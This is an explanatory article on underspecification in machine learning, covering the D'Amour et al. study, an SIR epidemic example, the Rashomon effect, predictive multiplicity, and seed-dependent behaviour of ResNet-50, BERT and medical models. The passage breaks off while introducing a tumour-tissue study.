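# Underspecification: why equally accurate machine-learning models behave differently once deployed

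## What it means for training to leave a model underspecified

A procedure for training machine-learning models is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and 38 colleagues, most of them at Google, named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained image, language and medical models, often changing only a random number, and found that the resulting models behaved differently on unfamiliar data.

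### How a model comes out of training

In the most common setting, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it, or a patient's record with what later happened to the patient. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. During training, a program runs some examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The starting weights and the order of the examples are arbitrary. A random-number generator produces both, and a single number, the random seed, determines what it produces. Training again with a different seed and everything else unchanged gives different weights. Each finished set of weights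 defines one predictor, a function from inputs to outputs.

Low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a predictor will do well on new cases, since a large enough function can simply memorise the examples. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they set aside a random part of the data before training and score the finished predictor on it. Because the split is random, the held-out examples are a fair sample of the training distribution, meaning the population of cases from which all the data came. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the predictor's accuracy on further cases from that population, and often a precise one. If a predictor gets 90% of 10,000 held-out cases right, its accuracy on the whole population is almost certainly within a percentage point of 90%.

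A test score is an average over one population. A predictor that is 90% accurate in every part of that population has the same score as one that is 95% accurate on nine-tenths of it and 45% accurate on the remaining tenth. The score also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on cases from another hospital, camera or year. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the cases a model is used on.

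People who build a model usually want more than good average performance. They may want it to work for every group of patients, ignore a speaker's sex, or keep working when the camera changes. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their pipeline enforces. In the journal version of the original study, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure people follow to train and validate a predictor, so it includes the tests as well as the data and code. The same training code can therefore be badly underspecified under one set of tests and less so under a stricter set.

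### More unknowns than equations

A simple equation illustrates underspecification. Infinitely many pairs of numbers solve x + y = 10, including 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 8 and 2. Twice the sum is 20 for every solution, but x − y is −4, 0 or 6 for these three pairs, and the equation doesn't determine which value is right.

A computer program that looks for two numbers that add up to 10 will return a single pair, even though many pairs work. Suppose the program starts from a guess and adjusts both numbers in small steps, in the direction that closes the gap to 10 fastest. It arrives at (5, 5) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (8, 2) if it starts from (6, 0). Both are exact solutions, and they differ only because the starting guesses were different.

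Training a modern neural network resembles this search, with millions of unknowns or more. The definitions carry over with a little notation. Write P for the training distribution, and loss(f(x), y) for the penalty when predictor f outputs f(x) and the right answer is y. The risk of f is its average penalty over P:

risk(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The held-out score is an estimate of this quantity. Let r* be the lowest risk that any predictor from the pipeline attains, and let ε be a margin too small for anyone to care about. The near-optimal set is then

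F* = {every f the pipeline could return with risk(f) ≤ r* + ε}.

A pipeline is underspecified when F* holds many predictors that are distinct as functions, meaning that their outputs differ on some inputs. Different weights are not enough, because reordering a neural network's internal units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Having many distinct functions in F* is also harmless for any purpose on which they behave alike, just as the many solutions of x + y = 10 are harmless to someone who only wants the sum.

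### An epidemic forecast, worked through

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* illustrates the effect with a textbook model of epidemics that has only two unknowns. The susceptible-infected-recovered model, SIR for short, divides a population into the share s who can still catch a disease, the share i who have it and can pass it on, and the share r who no longer can. An infected person passes the disease to β others a day while everybody around is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Three equations describe the flow:

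ds/dt = −β s i,  di/dt = β s i − i/D,  dr/dt = i/D.

Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the middle equation shrinks to di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) i. Infections then grow exponentially:

i(t) ≈ i(0) × e^((β − 1/D) t).

That curve depends on β and D only through the difference β − 1/D, so a fast-spreading disease with quick recovery can produce the same early curve as a slower-spreading one with slow recovery. For example, β − 1/D is 0.3 a day when β = 0.8 and D = 2, when β = 0.5 and D = 5, and when β = 0.35 and D = 20, so infections double roughly every 2.3 days in all three cases. If ten people in a city of a million are infected today, each pair of values gives about 670 infected people in two weeks.

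After that they diverge. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) points out that the short run depends on the difference between the two rates, and the long run on their quotient. The quotient is the reproduction number R = β × D, the number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible.

The height of the peak follows from R in a few lines. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, a trick that *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) also uses, and leaves di/ds = −1 + 1/(R s). Integrating from a start where s is almost 1 and i almost 0 gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. Infections stop rising when each infected person infects exactly one other, which happens at s = 1/R. Put that value in, and the peak share is

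i_max = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the same result and tabulates peaks of 15%, 30% and 53% for R of 2, 3 and 6. The last column here comes from his equation for the share of people who eventually catch the disease.

| β per day | D in days | Early growth per day | R | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 8% | 64% |
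| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% | 89% |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.3 | 7 | 58% | over 99% |

For the city of a million, that is the difference between about 81,000 and about 579,000 people infected at once, which matters for hospital planning.

When the data do not determine the forecast, the starting values used in fitting can. Suppose an analyst measures an early growth rate of 0.3 and has a program adjust β and D in small steps to shrink the squared gap between β − 1/D and 0.3. The size of each parameter's adjustment depends on how strongly the gap responds to that parameter. A small change in β changes the gap by the same amount, but the same change in D has only about 1/D² as much effect, which is 1/25 at D = 5 and 1/400 at D = 20. The program therefore changes mostly β and leaves D close to its starting value.

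In each case, the search starts at β = 0.4. With a first guess of 2 days for D, it ends near β = 0.78 and D = 2.1, and the forecast peak is 9%. With a first guess of 5 days, it ends at β = 0.5 and D = 5, with a peak of 23%. With a first guess of 20 days, it ends at β = 0.35 and D = 20, with a peak of 58%. Each fit is perfect. A held-out test would not rule out any of them either, because all three would predict a few randomly hidden days from the first two weeks equally well. The forecast therefore depends on the analyst's first guess for D, which might have been a software default. In a neural network, the random seed can have the same effect.

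The example is simpler than a real outbreak, whose early curve is not quite exponential. With perfect data, the slight bend in the curve would in principle be enough to recover both β and D, but the noise in real counts hides it. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic 1,000 times with a true reproduction number (R) of 3, added noise at a level they chose for illustration, and fitted the model to each run. The estimates lay along a line of constant growth rate, with R ranging from 1.88 to 5.01. Their data continued past the point when over half the population had caught the disease.

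More early counts do little to help. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) finds that during the exponential phase the plausible parameter values concentrate on a surface where the growth rate is the same, and concludes that early data are a poor basis for forecasting what happens if people reduce β by taking precautions or shorten D with treatment. In the simulations of *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), recovery rates became well determined only once the data covered later phases of the epidemic. A faster approach is to measure D directly by recording how long individual patients stay infectious, and then calculate β from the growth rate.

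This difficulty mattered in practice during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, fitted a richer model to case counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to estimate how much of the spread came from contact with the dead. Very different estimates fitted the counts equally well. They implied different reproduction numbers and different benefits from sending out trained burial teams, a measure governments had to decide on at the time.

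### Failures that every copy shares and failures that vary

A model can do badly in use for reasons unrelated to underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from the ones underspecification causes. Suppose someone trains an image model to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, using photographs from a single collector who laid every poisonous specimen on dark cloth and every edible one on white. The cloth is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Walkers will use the model in the woods, where there is no cloth.

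Suppose first that many of the photographs are blurred, so that the gills and cap often leave the species in doubt while the cloth always identifies it. The predictor with the lowest risk on this collection then relies on the cloth. Training that works as intended will find that predictor whatever the seed, and every copy will fail in the wood in much the same way. This is a structural failure, because the predictor that does best on the training distribution, and therefore on held-out data, is the wrong one for deployment.

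If every photograph is sharp, a predictor that uses only the gills and one that uses only the cloth both score 100%. Both belong to the near-optimal set, along with any number of mixtures, and the training pipeline has no criterion for choosing among them. Because of this underspecification, some models retrained with new seeds may work in the woods while others make mistakes that poison people.

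A developer can tell structural failure from underspecification, up to a point, by retraining the model several times. If all the copies lose the same amount of accuracy on mushrooms in the wood, the cause is probably structural. If some stay accurate and others do much worse, the pipeline is underspecified. To fix a structural failure, the developer must change the data or accept a lower held-out score. An underspecified pipeline can already produce a predictor that works in the wood without lowering the held-out score, but someone needs a way to recognise it.

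Real models often show both a general drop and a spread around it. A spread between copies proves underspecification if it exceeds the measurement noise, but agreement between copies doesn't rule it out, because new seeds sample only those parts of the near-optimal set that a particular training procedure tends to reach. If every analyst in the epidemic example had begun with a guess close to 5 days, all their forecasts would have shown a peak near 23%. A reader comparing them might have concluded that the data determined the peak, when the forecasts agreed because the analysts had started from similar guesses.

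### Stress tests

Recognising the predictor that works calls for a test of the thing that matters. A stress test is an evaluation built to check a required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. D'Amour and colleagues work with three kinds:

- By subgroup: score a model that diagnoses skin conditions separately for patients of each skin type.
- Under shift: score an image classifier on photographs that someone has deliberately pixelated.
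- By matched pairs: change "he" to "she" in a sentence and see whether the output changes when it should not.

A subgroup test can use the ordinary held-out data but scores each group separately, so it would catch the predictor with 45% accuracy on a tenth of the population. A test under shift needs new or altered data, and the value of altered data depends on how well it represents what the model will encounter in use. Matched pairs don't need correct answers, but the developer must know the subject well enough to be sure that the edit is irrelevant to the task. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) gives the time of day in a medical record as one example. A prediction about a patient should presumably stay the same when only the time of day changes.

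A model that passes one stress test can fail another. Each test checks only the requirement it measures, so near-optimal predictors that pass may still behave differently in any respect that nobody thought to test.

### Rashomon and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew well before deep learning that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to the same incident give very different accounts of it. His simplest example is a search for the best equation that uses five out of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three illustrative equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. An analyst would name different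 variables as important causes depending on which equation they published.

Breiman had also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour writes that he finished the 2020 study before noticing that Breiman had already included a small version of its experiment.

Breiman was concerned with explanation. If several models fit equally well but each implies a different account of how the data arose, nobody should draw conclusions from just one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates his point that the statistician cannot determine which of the models generated the data. Breiman suggested averaging over many competing models, which makes predictions steadier. D'Amour doubts that this solves the underlying problem, since averaging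 contradictory causal models rarely gives the right causal answer. The three epidemic peaks average to about 30%, but the case counts support that figure no better than they support 8% or 58%.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems in which nearly equally accurate models give different predictions for the same individual. They measure it in two ways, both relative to a baseline model. Ambiguity is the share of individuals whose prediction at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

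Their smallest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, placed at the corners of a square, with positive cases on one diagonal and negative on the other. A straight line can classify at most three corners correctly. There are four ways to do this, each with 75% accuracy and a different corner wrong. Any two of these classifiers differ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. On every point, one of the four differs from the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

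The numbers are smaller on real data but still substantial. In a well-known dataset on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but reversed its prediction for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on the choice of model. Yes-or-no predictions can also hide some of the disagreement between models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions, although one puts a given person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

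The disagreement described so far occurs on data from the training distribution, where the models' test scores limit it. When two yes-or-no predictors disagree about a case, one of them must be wrong, so they can disagree on no more cases than the sum of their errors. Marx and colleagues prove this bound, showing that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance allowed to competitors. Two models that each err on 2% of cases can disagree on at most 4%.

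This limit does not apply to other data. The mushroom model that uses the gills and the one that uses the cloth give the same answer for every photograph in the collection, so they show no predictive multiplicity there. They are a Rashomon pair because they use different features to produce the same output. If the same mushrooms are photographed again with the cloths swapped, the two models disagree about every one.

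## The case that test accuracy leaves deployment behaviour open

A developer who trains a model several times usually keeps the copy with the best held-out score and treats copies with equal scores as interchangeable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues argue that this habit leaves much of a model's behaviour after deployment to chance. In the mushroom example, a pipeline that compares models only by their held-out scores has no basis for choosing the model that uses the gills over the one that uses the cloth. D'Amour and Heller point out that the hardware, as well as the random seed, can determine which one it returns.

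A bigger held-out test doesn't help. It measures risk(f) more precisely, but the predictors in the near-optimal set F* all have practically the same risk, so a more precise measurement will not separate them in any useful way. Let S(f) be a predictor's score on some stress test. All that a near-best held-out score guarantees about S(f) is

min S(g) ≤ S(f) ≤ max S(g), with g ranging over F*.

A developer can predict S(f) closely from the held-out score if the lowest and highest values of S(f) among models with that score are close together; otherwise, the developer knows little about S(f) until someone measures it.

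Training procedures favour some solutions in F* over others, so the choice is "arbitrary" but not purely random. In the epidemic example, the program favoured values of D close to its first guess. The favoured solution may happen to be the one the developer wants, and D'Amour and Heller claim only that nothing guarantees this.

A later paper, *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, starts from a formal definition of underspecification and concludes that developers can't use accuracy on familiar data to choose a model for unfamiliar data unless they make further assumptions. Its method trains several models under a constraint that forces each to rely on different predictive features. The number of models that can satisfy the constraint measures how underspecified the task is. Standard training misses most of the features that this method finds.

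The argument is general, but it matters in practice only if the near-optimal sets of real pipelines contain predictors that differ in ways people care about, which experiments have to establish. D'Amour and colleagues became slightly more careful on this point between versions of their paper. They wrote in the abstract of the 2020 preprint that they show the problem appearing in a wide variety of practical pipelines, and in the 2022 journal version that they "provide evidence" that it has substantive implications for such pipelines.

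### Equal error, different weak spots

Before turning to real systems, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a model simple enough for mathematics to describe. A random-feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the final step. It computes

f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + θ₂σ(w₂·x) + … + θ_N σ(w_N·x).

Each w is a list of random weights, fixed at the start, and w·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by that list. The function σ makes the result nonlinear, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the θs, which set how much each of the N features counts. When there are more features than training examples, some choice of θs will generally fit every example exactly.

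Two models can be fitted to the same data, each with its own random draw of the weights. If the models are large, their ordinary error is practically the same. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the average of the inputs slightly, in a direction calculated from one model's random weights. That model's error roughly tripled, while the other's hardly changed.

A rough geometric picture helps explain the asymmetry. Adding the same small vector to every input changes a model's output more if the output is steeper in that direction. The harmful steepness comes partly from the random weights, so each model is most vulnerable in a different direction. In a space with many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.03, so a step in one direction moves the input very little in the other.

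The calculation proves that equally accurate models can respond very differently to a small shift. It gives little idea of how often they do so in practice, because the shift was computed from one model's weights in order to damage that model. A hospital that buys a new camera does not choose it for its effect on a particular model. Finding out whether ordinary changes like this also make equally accurate models behave differently requires real data.

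### Retraining and stress-testing

D'Amour and colleagues tested this in pipelines from several fields, using the same procedure each time. They first trained a group of predictors that differed in some small respect, usually just the random seed. They varied only things that no engineer would regard as a design decision, so that better or worse engineering could not explain any difference in behaviour.

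They then checked that the copies' held-out scores were practically equal. Without this check, the experiment would show very little, because a copy that did badly on blurred photographs might simply be a worse model overall. After the check, they ran each copy through stress tests for requirements that someone deploying the model would plausibly have.

Some spread in stress-test results is inevitable, so its size matters most in comparison with the spread on the held-out test. If accuracy varies by a tenth of a point on ordinary data and by several points under stress, the held-out test has constrained accuracy on ordinary data but not accuracy under stress.

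It also matters whether the held-out score predicts the stress score. If the copies that do slightly better on ordinary data reliably do much better under stress, a developer could choose by held-out score, provided the test was large enough to rank the copies. If the two scores are unrelated, the copy with the best held-out score is no more likely to do well on the stress test than one picked at random.

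Finally, D'Amour and colleagues asked whether the differences were systematic. Copies that learned different rules should differ in a pattern, for example by failing repeatedly on the same type of sentence or by resembling other copies with the same ancestry. Scattered errors would be easier to dismiss as noise. This matters because *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) attributes most of the spread between runs of one language model to the limited size of the test set.

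D'Amour and Heller report that small changes of this kind produced substantial variation in every field they tested, including medical imaging, health records and genomics. The image and language experiments illustrate the comparison most clearly.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues used different seeds to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. They trained the copies on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

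The stress test was ImageNet-C, which contains the same test photographs after deliberate damage such as motion blur or a change in contrast. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about half a point on clean photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. Every copy also did much worse on pixelated photographs than on clean ones.

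D'Amour and Heller describe the variation on some of these tests as larger "by orders of magnitude" than on the standard test. For pixelation, the standard deviation is a little over 20 times as large, which is one order of magnitude. The phrase fits the ratio of the variances better, since that is in the hundreds.

How much could a developer gain by keeping the copy with the best clean score? The best of 50 typically lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. For bell-shaped scores, its expected advantage on pixelated photographs is therefore

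2.25 × r × 2.4 points,

where r is the correlation between clean and pixelated accuracy. A correlation of zero gives no advantage. A correlation of 0.2 gives about one point, and only a correlation close to 1 would bring the developer near the top of the range, more than five points above the average. The developer would do better to measure accuracy on pixelated photographs directly.

Even that would cover only pixelation. D'Amour and Heller plotted the copies' results on four kinds of damage side by side and highlighted one arbitrarily chosen copy. Its relative performance on one kind was a poor guide to its relative performance on the others. One copy cannot show how general this pattern is, but it does show that robustness to damaged images need not be a single quality.

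Copies with equal average accuracy can still disagree about individual photographs, so D'Amour and colleagues counted how often pairs of copies gave different labels. They compared the rate of disagreement on ImageNet with the rate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. They did the same for 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger image model from Google first trained on 300 million other images.

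| Model | Copies | Pairs disagree on ImageNet | Pairs disagree on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 16% | 51% |
| BiT | 30 | 6% | 25% |

The rise is partly due to ObjectNet being harder. When both copies misclassify a photograph, they often give different labels, because there are hundreds of wrong ones. The 51% therefore includes photographs that both copies get wrong, as well as those that only one gets right. Even so, a user who sent the same unusual photographs to two equally accurate ResNet-50s would get different answers about half the time.

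The BiT copies disagree less in absolute terms than the ResNet-50 copies, but their disagreement grows by a larger factor, about four compared with about three. All 30 BiT copies started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in fine-tuning, so the experiment leaves out any variation that repeating the pretraining would have added. Each ResNet-50 copy was trained from scratch.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

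The clearest early demonstration of the effect in language came before the D'Amour study, in McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). BERT is a Google language model, pretrained largely by filling in hidden words in a great deal of text, which developers then fine-tune for a particular task. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same public checkpoint, so its weights were identical at the start of every run. They varied only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

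The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". All 100 copies were trained on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI pairs they had not seen.

The copies also gave mostly the same individual answers. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the 9,815 held-out pairs. All 100 copies got 6,526 pairs right, and all 100 got 526 wrong. From this test alone, a developer would have had good reason to treat them as one model.

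McCoy and colleagues then ran the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model uses grammar or one of three shortcuts. The first shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This works on many natural sentences, but it wrongly treats "The doctor was paid by the actor" as implying "The doctor paid the actor". The second is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The third is to assume that a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

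HANS includes pairs for which a shortcut gives the right answer as well as pairs for which it gives the wrong one. In the categories where the shortcuts work, every copy scored at least 93%. Where word overlap misleads, accuracy ran from 5% for the worst copy to 55% for the best, with a mean of 28%. The five types of sentence in that category behaved very differently:

| Type of sentence | A false inference of this type | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
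|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
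| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Basic grammar is enough to tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not mean "the lawyer visited the doctor". Some copies of the model got this wrong every time, while others got it right about two times in three. The copies differed only in a small set of starting weights and the order of the training examples.

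The passive sentences look more like a structural failure. Every copy accepted nearly all of the false inferences, so choosing a different one of the 100 would not have helped. The same holds for most pairs built on an unbroken run of words, a category in which no copy scored above 14% overall. Retraining therefore revealed both types of failure in a single test. The uniform failures could come from the MNLI data or from the pretrained BERT that all 100 copies started from.

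The best and worst copies had learned different things about word order, though neither had learned enough to be called a good reader of English. The best copy answered "implies" for at least 93% of the overlap pairs where that was correct and for only about 45% of those where it was wrong, so it was often distinguishing between them rather than guessing. The worst copy answered "implies" for 95% of the pairs where it was wrong. Even so, the best overall score on HANS was only 55%, and guessing would give 50%.

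Among the 526 held-out pairs that every copy got wrong, McCoy and colleagues found some in which the premise and hypothesis share many words but the premise does not imply the hypothesis. In one premise, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis switches the horses' names. Such pairs are too rare in MNLI to affect the overall score much, so aiming for a high score does little to produce models that get them right.

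Similar variation had appeared earlier in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Weber and others, who trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols in a sequence. All had over 99% accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one unfamiliar set ranged from near zero to over 90%. The researchers had, however, deliberately left certain examples out of the training set. MNLI is a collection of natural English that nobody had designed to be ambiguous, so the HANS result is more relevant to ordinary practice.

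McCoy and colleagues think the cause is probably a large number of local minima, solutions that no small adjustment of the weights can improve. If training favours many of them equally, the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one it reaches. Later work gives this explanation some support. Two copies lie in the same basin if the error stays low as one copy's weights are gradually changed into the other's, and in separate basins if the error rises along the way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that sorting the 100 copies by basin gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their results on the overlap pairs. The more successful group used grammatical features, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

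This is strong evidence that the differences are systematic. If the copies had only made scattered errors on hard sentences, we wouldn't expect them to fall into the same groups when researchers sorted them by how the error varies between two sets of weights, a measure far removed from HANS.

### Pretraining BERT again

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if someone repeated BERT's pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues did so, pretraining BERT five times from different seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times, which gave 100 predictors per task. On the MNLI inference task, these scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied considerably more on most of the stress tests, including HANS.

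They used the same design to test for reliance on gender stereotypes. One of the tasks was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. For a given occupation, such as nurse, the stress test compares two ratings:

gap = similarity(sentence about a woman, same sentence about a nurse) − similarity(sentence about a man, same sentence about a nurse).

A predictor that ignores gender would have a gap near zero for every occupation. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the gap for many occupations and correlated it with the share of women working in each. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.7, depending on the seeds. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of the variation in the gap that is associated with the share of women, which ranged from about 9% to about 49%.

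The range excludes zero, so all the predictors apparently share some association between gender and occupation, and the seeds affect how closely each one follows it. The correlation measures how consistently the gap tracks the statistics, not how large the gap is, so a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 could in principle have tiny gaps that do little harm. The result does show that the held-out score doesn't determine how closely the gap tracks the statistics. Accuracy on the similarity task was at most weakly related to this correlation, so picking the most accurate predictor would not have been a reliable way to get a less stereotyped one.

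D'Amour and colleagues found further variation on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, and on StereoSet, a benchmark that tests whether language models prefer stereotyped statements to alternatives. Which predictor is better depends on the application. A historian studying the stereotypes in a body of text might prefer a model that reproduces them faithfully, while a company that screens job applications would want the opposite. The held-out test can't help either of them choose, because both kinds of predictor score equally well on it.

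Having five families of 20 predictors made it possible to ask where the variation arises. If pretraining leaves no lasting mark, predictors from the same checkpoint should resemble one another no more than predictors from different checkpoints. D'Amour and colleagues measured this with an F statistic:

F = variance between pretrainings / variance within pretrainings.

The numerator of F measures how far apart the averages of the five families are, scaled for family size, and the denominator measures how much the 20 fine-tunings within a family differ. If the choice of checkpoint has no effect, F is close to 1 on average. (The preprint's table captions give the ratio upside down, but the text defines it in the usual way.) On the gender tests F was well above 1, which suggests that systematic differences between the checkpoints persist after fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues caution that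 the assumptions behind a formal significance test probably don't hold. Five pretrainings are also a small sample for estimating how much pretrainings differ.

The finding matters for developers who start from a published checkpoint, as most did with BERT. However many seeds they use for fine-tuning, they will see only the variation among models that share that checkpoint.

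## Evidence from medical models

Hospitals buy different cameras, stain tissue with different dyes and order blood tests at different hours, so a medical model is often used in conditions that its training data did not include. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* covers four medical experiments, which used retinal photographs, skin photographs, hospital records and genetic data. In their public summary, D'Amour and Heller gave the retina and skin results several paragraphs and a chart, and the other two a sentence each. The retina and skin results are weaker than their prominence suggests. The widest gap between equally accurate medical models comes from a separate study of tumour tissue.

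### Retinal photographs from a new camera

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness without treatment, so clinics screen for it by photographing the retina. A model that grades the photographs would help most where eye specialists are scarce, but some clinics there will use different types of camera from those that took the training images.

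Starting from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on retinal photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested the models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

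The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, but the new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. Even equally good copies will get slightly different scores on a finite set of images, and these chance differences are typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. They would be about √(3,712/287) ≈ 3.6 times as large on the new camera, so a spread two or three times as wide would by itself be very little evidence that the copies' accuracy truly differs more there.

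To check whether sample size explained the result, D'Amour and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ten AUCs on each set and compared the two:

z = (SD on the new camera − SD on the standard test) / standard error of the difference.

The result was z = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007. If the two spreads were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about seven times in a thousand. The standard error in the formula accounts for the uncertainty in each spread, but it does not by itself correct for the tendency of a small test set to make the spread look wider, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value implies. The test also included only one new camera type, and another might have produced a wider spread or none.

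A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted event occurs. If it gives each of 100 eyes a 30% chance of disease, about 30 of them have it. Two of the ten copies had nearly identical calibration on every camera type in the training data, but clearly different calibration on the new one. On the new camera type, the same predicted probability therefore corresponded to a different actual risk depending on the copy, which would matter to a clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability.

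A difference of this kind may not affect AUC at all. For example, halving all of a model's probabilities leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so its AUC stays the same. This comparison covers only one of the 45 possible pairs among the ten copies, so it shows that copies can differ in this way but not how often they do.

### Skin conditions by skin type

D'Amour and colleagues used the same design to test a model that identifies common skin conditions from photographs. They fine-tuned ten copies of the model and scored each one separately by the patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, pale skin that burns easily, to type VI, the darkest. Many conditions look different on dark and light skin.

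Overall accuracy was stable across the ten copies, but accuracy within some skin types varied more. It varied most in types II and IV, which had 437 and 798 cases in a test set of about 4,100. Accuracy again varies more by chance in smaller groups, so we would expect chance differences about three times as large for type II as for the whole test set, and a little over twice as large for type IV.

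D'Amour and colleagues found more variation than sampling noise would explain only in type IV, with a p-value of 0.03. For type II the p-value was 0.29, so chance alone would often produce a spread that wide. Even the type IV result is weaker evidence because they examined more than one group. If the seed had no real effect, at least one of two independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time, and at least one of five would do so about 14% of the time. They rightly call the analysis exploratory.

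The skin types are uncertain because, according to D'Amour and Heller, laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from old photographs and may have made mistakes. Random mistakes mix the groups and tend to make them look more alike, so they could have hidden a real effect of the seed as easily as weakened a false one.

D'Amour and Heller nonetheless write in their summary that the seed "induced similar variation" across skin types to that across cameras, and they give no p-values. The retina result is moderate evidence from one camera, and the skin result justifies a larger test. In both experiments, all ten copies shared one pretrained network, as did the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT.

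### Tumour tissue from an unseen hospital

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found much larger differences on Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of small patches cut from microscope images of lymph nodes. The model has to decide whether each patch contains breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The training patches come from several hospitals, and the stress test uses patches from a hospital not in the training data.

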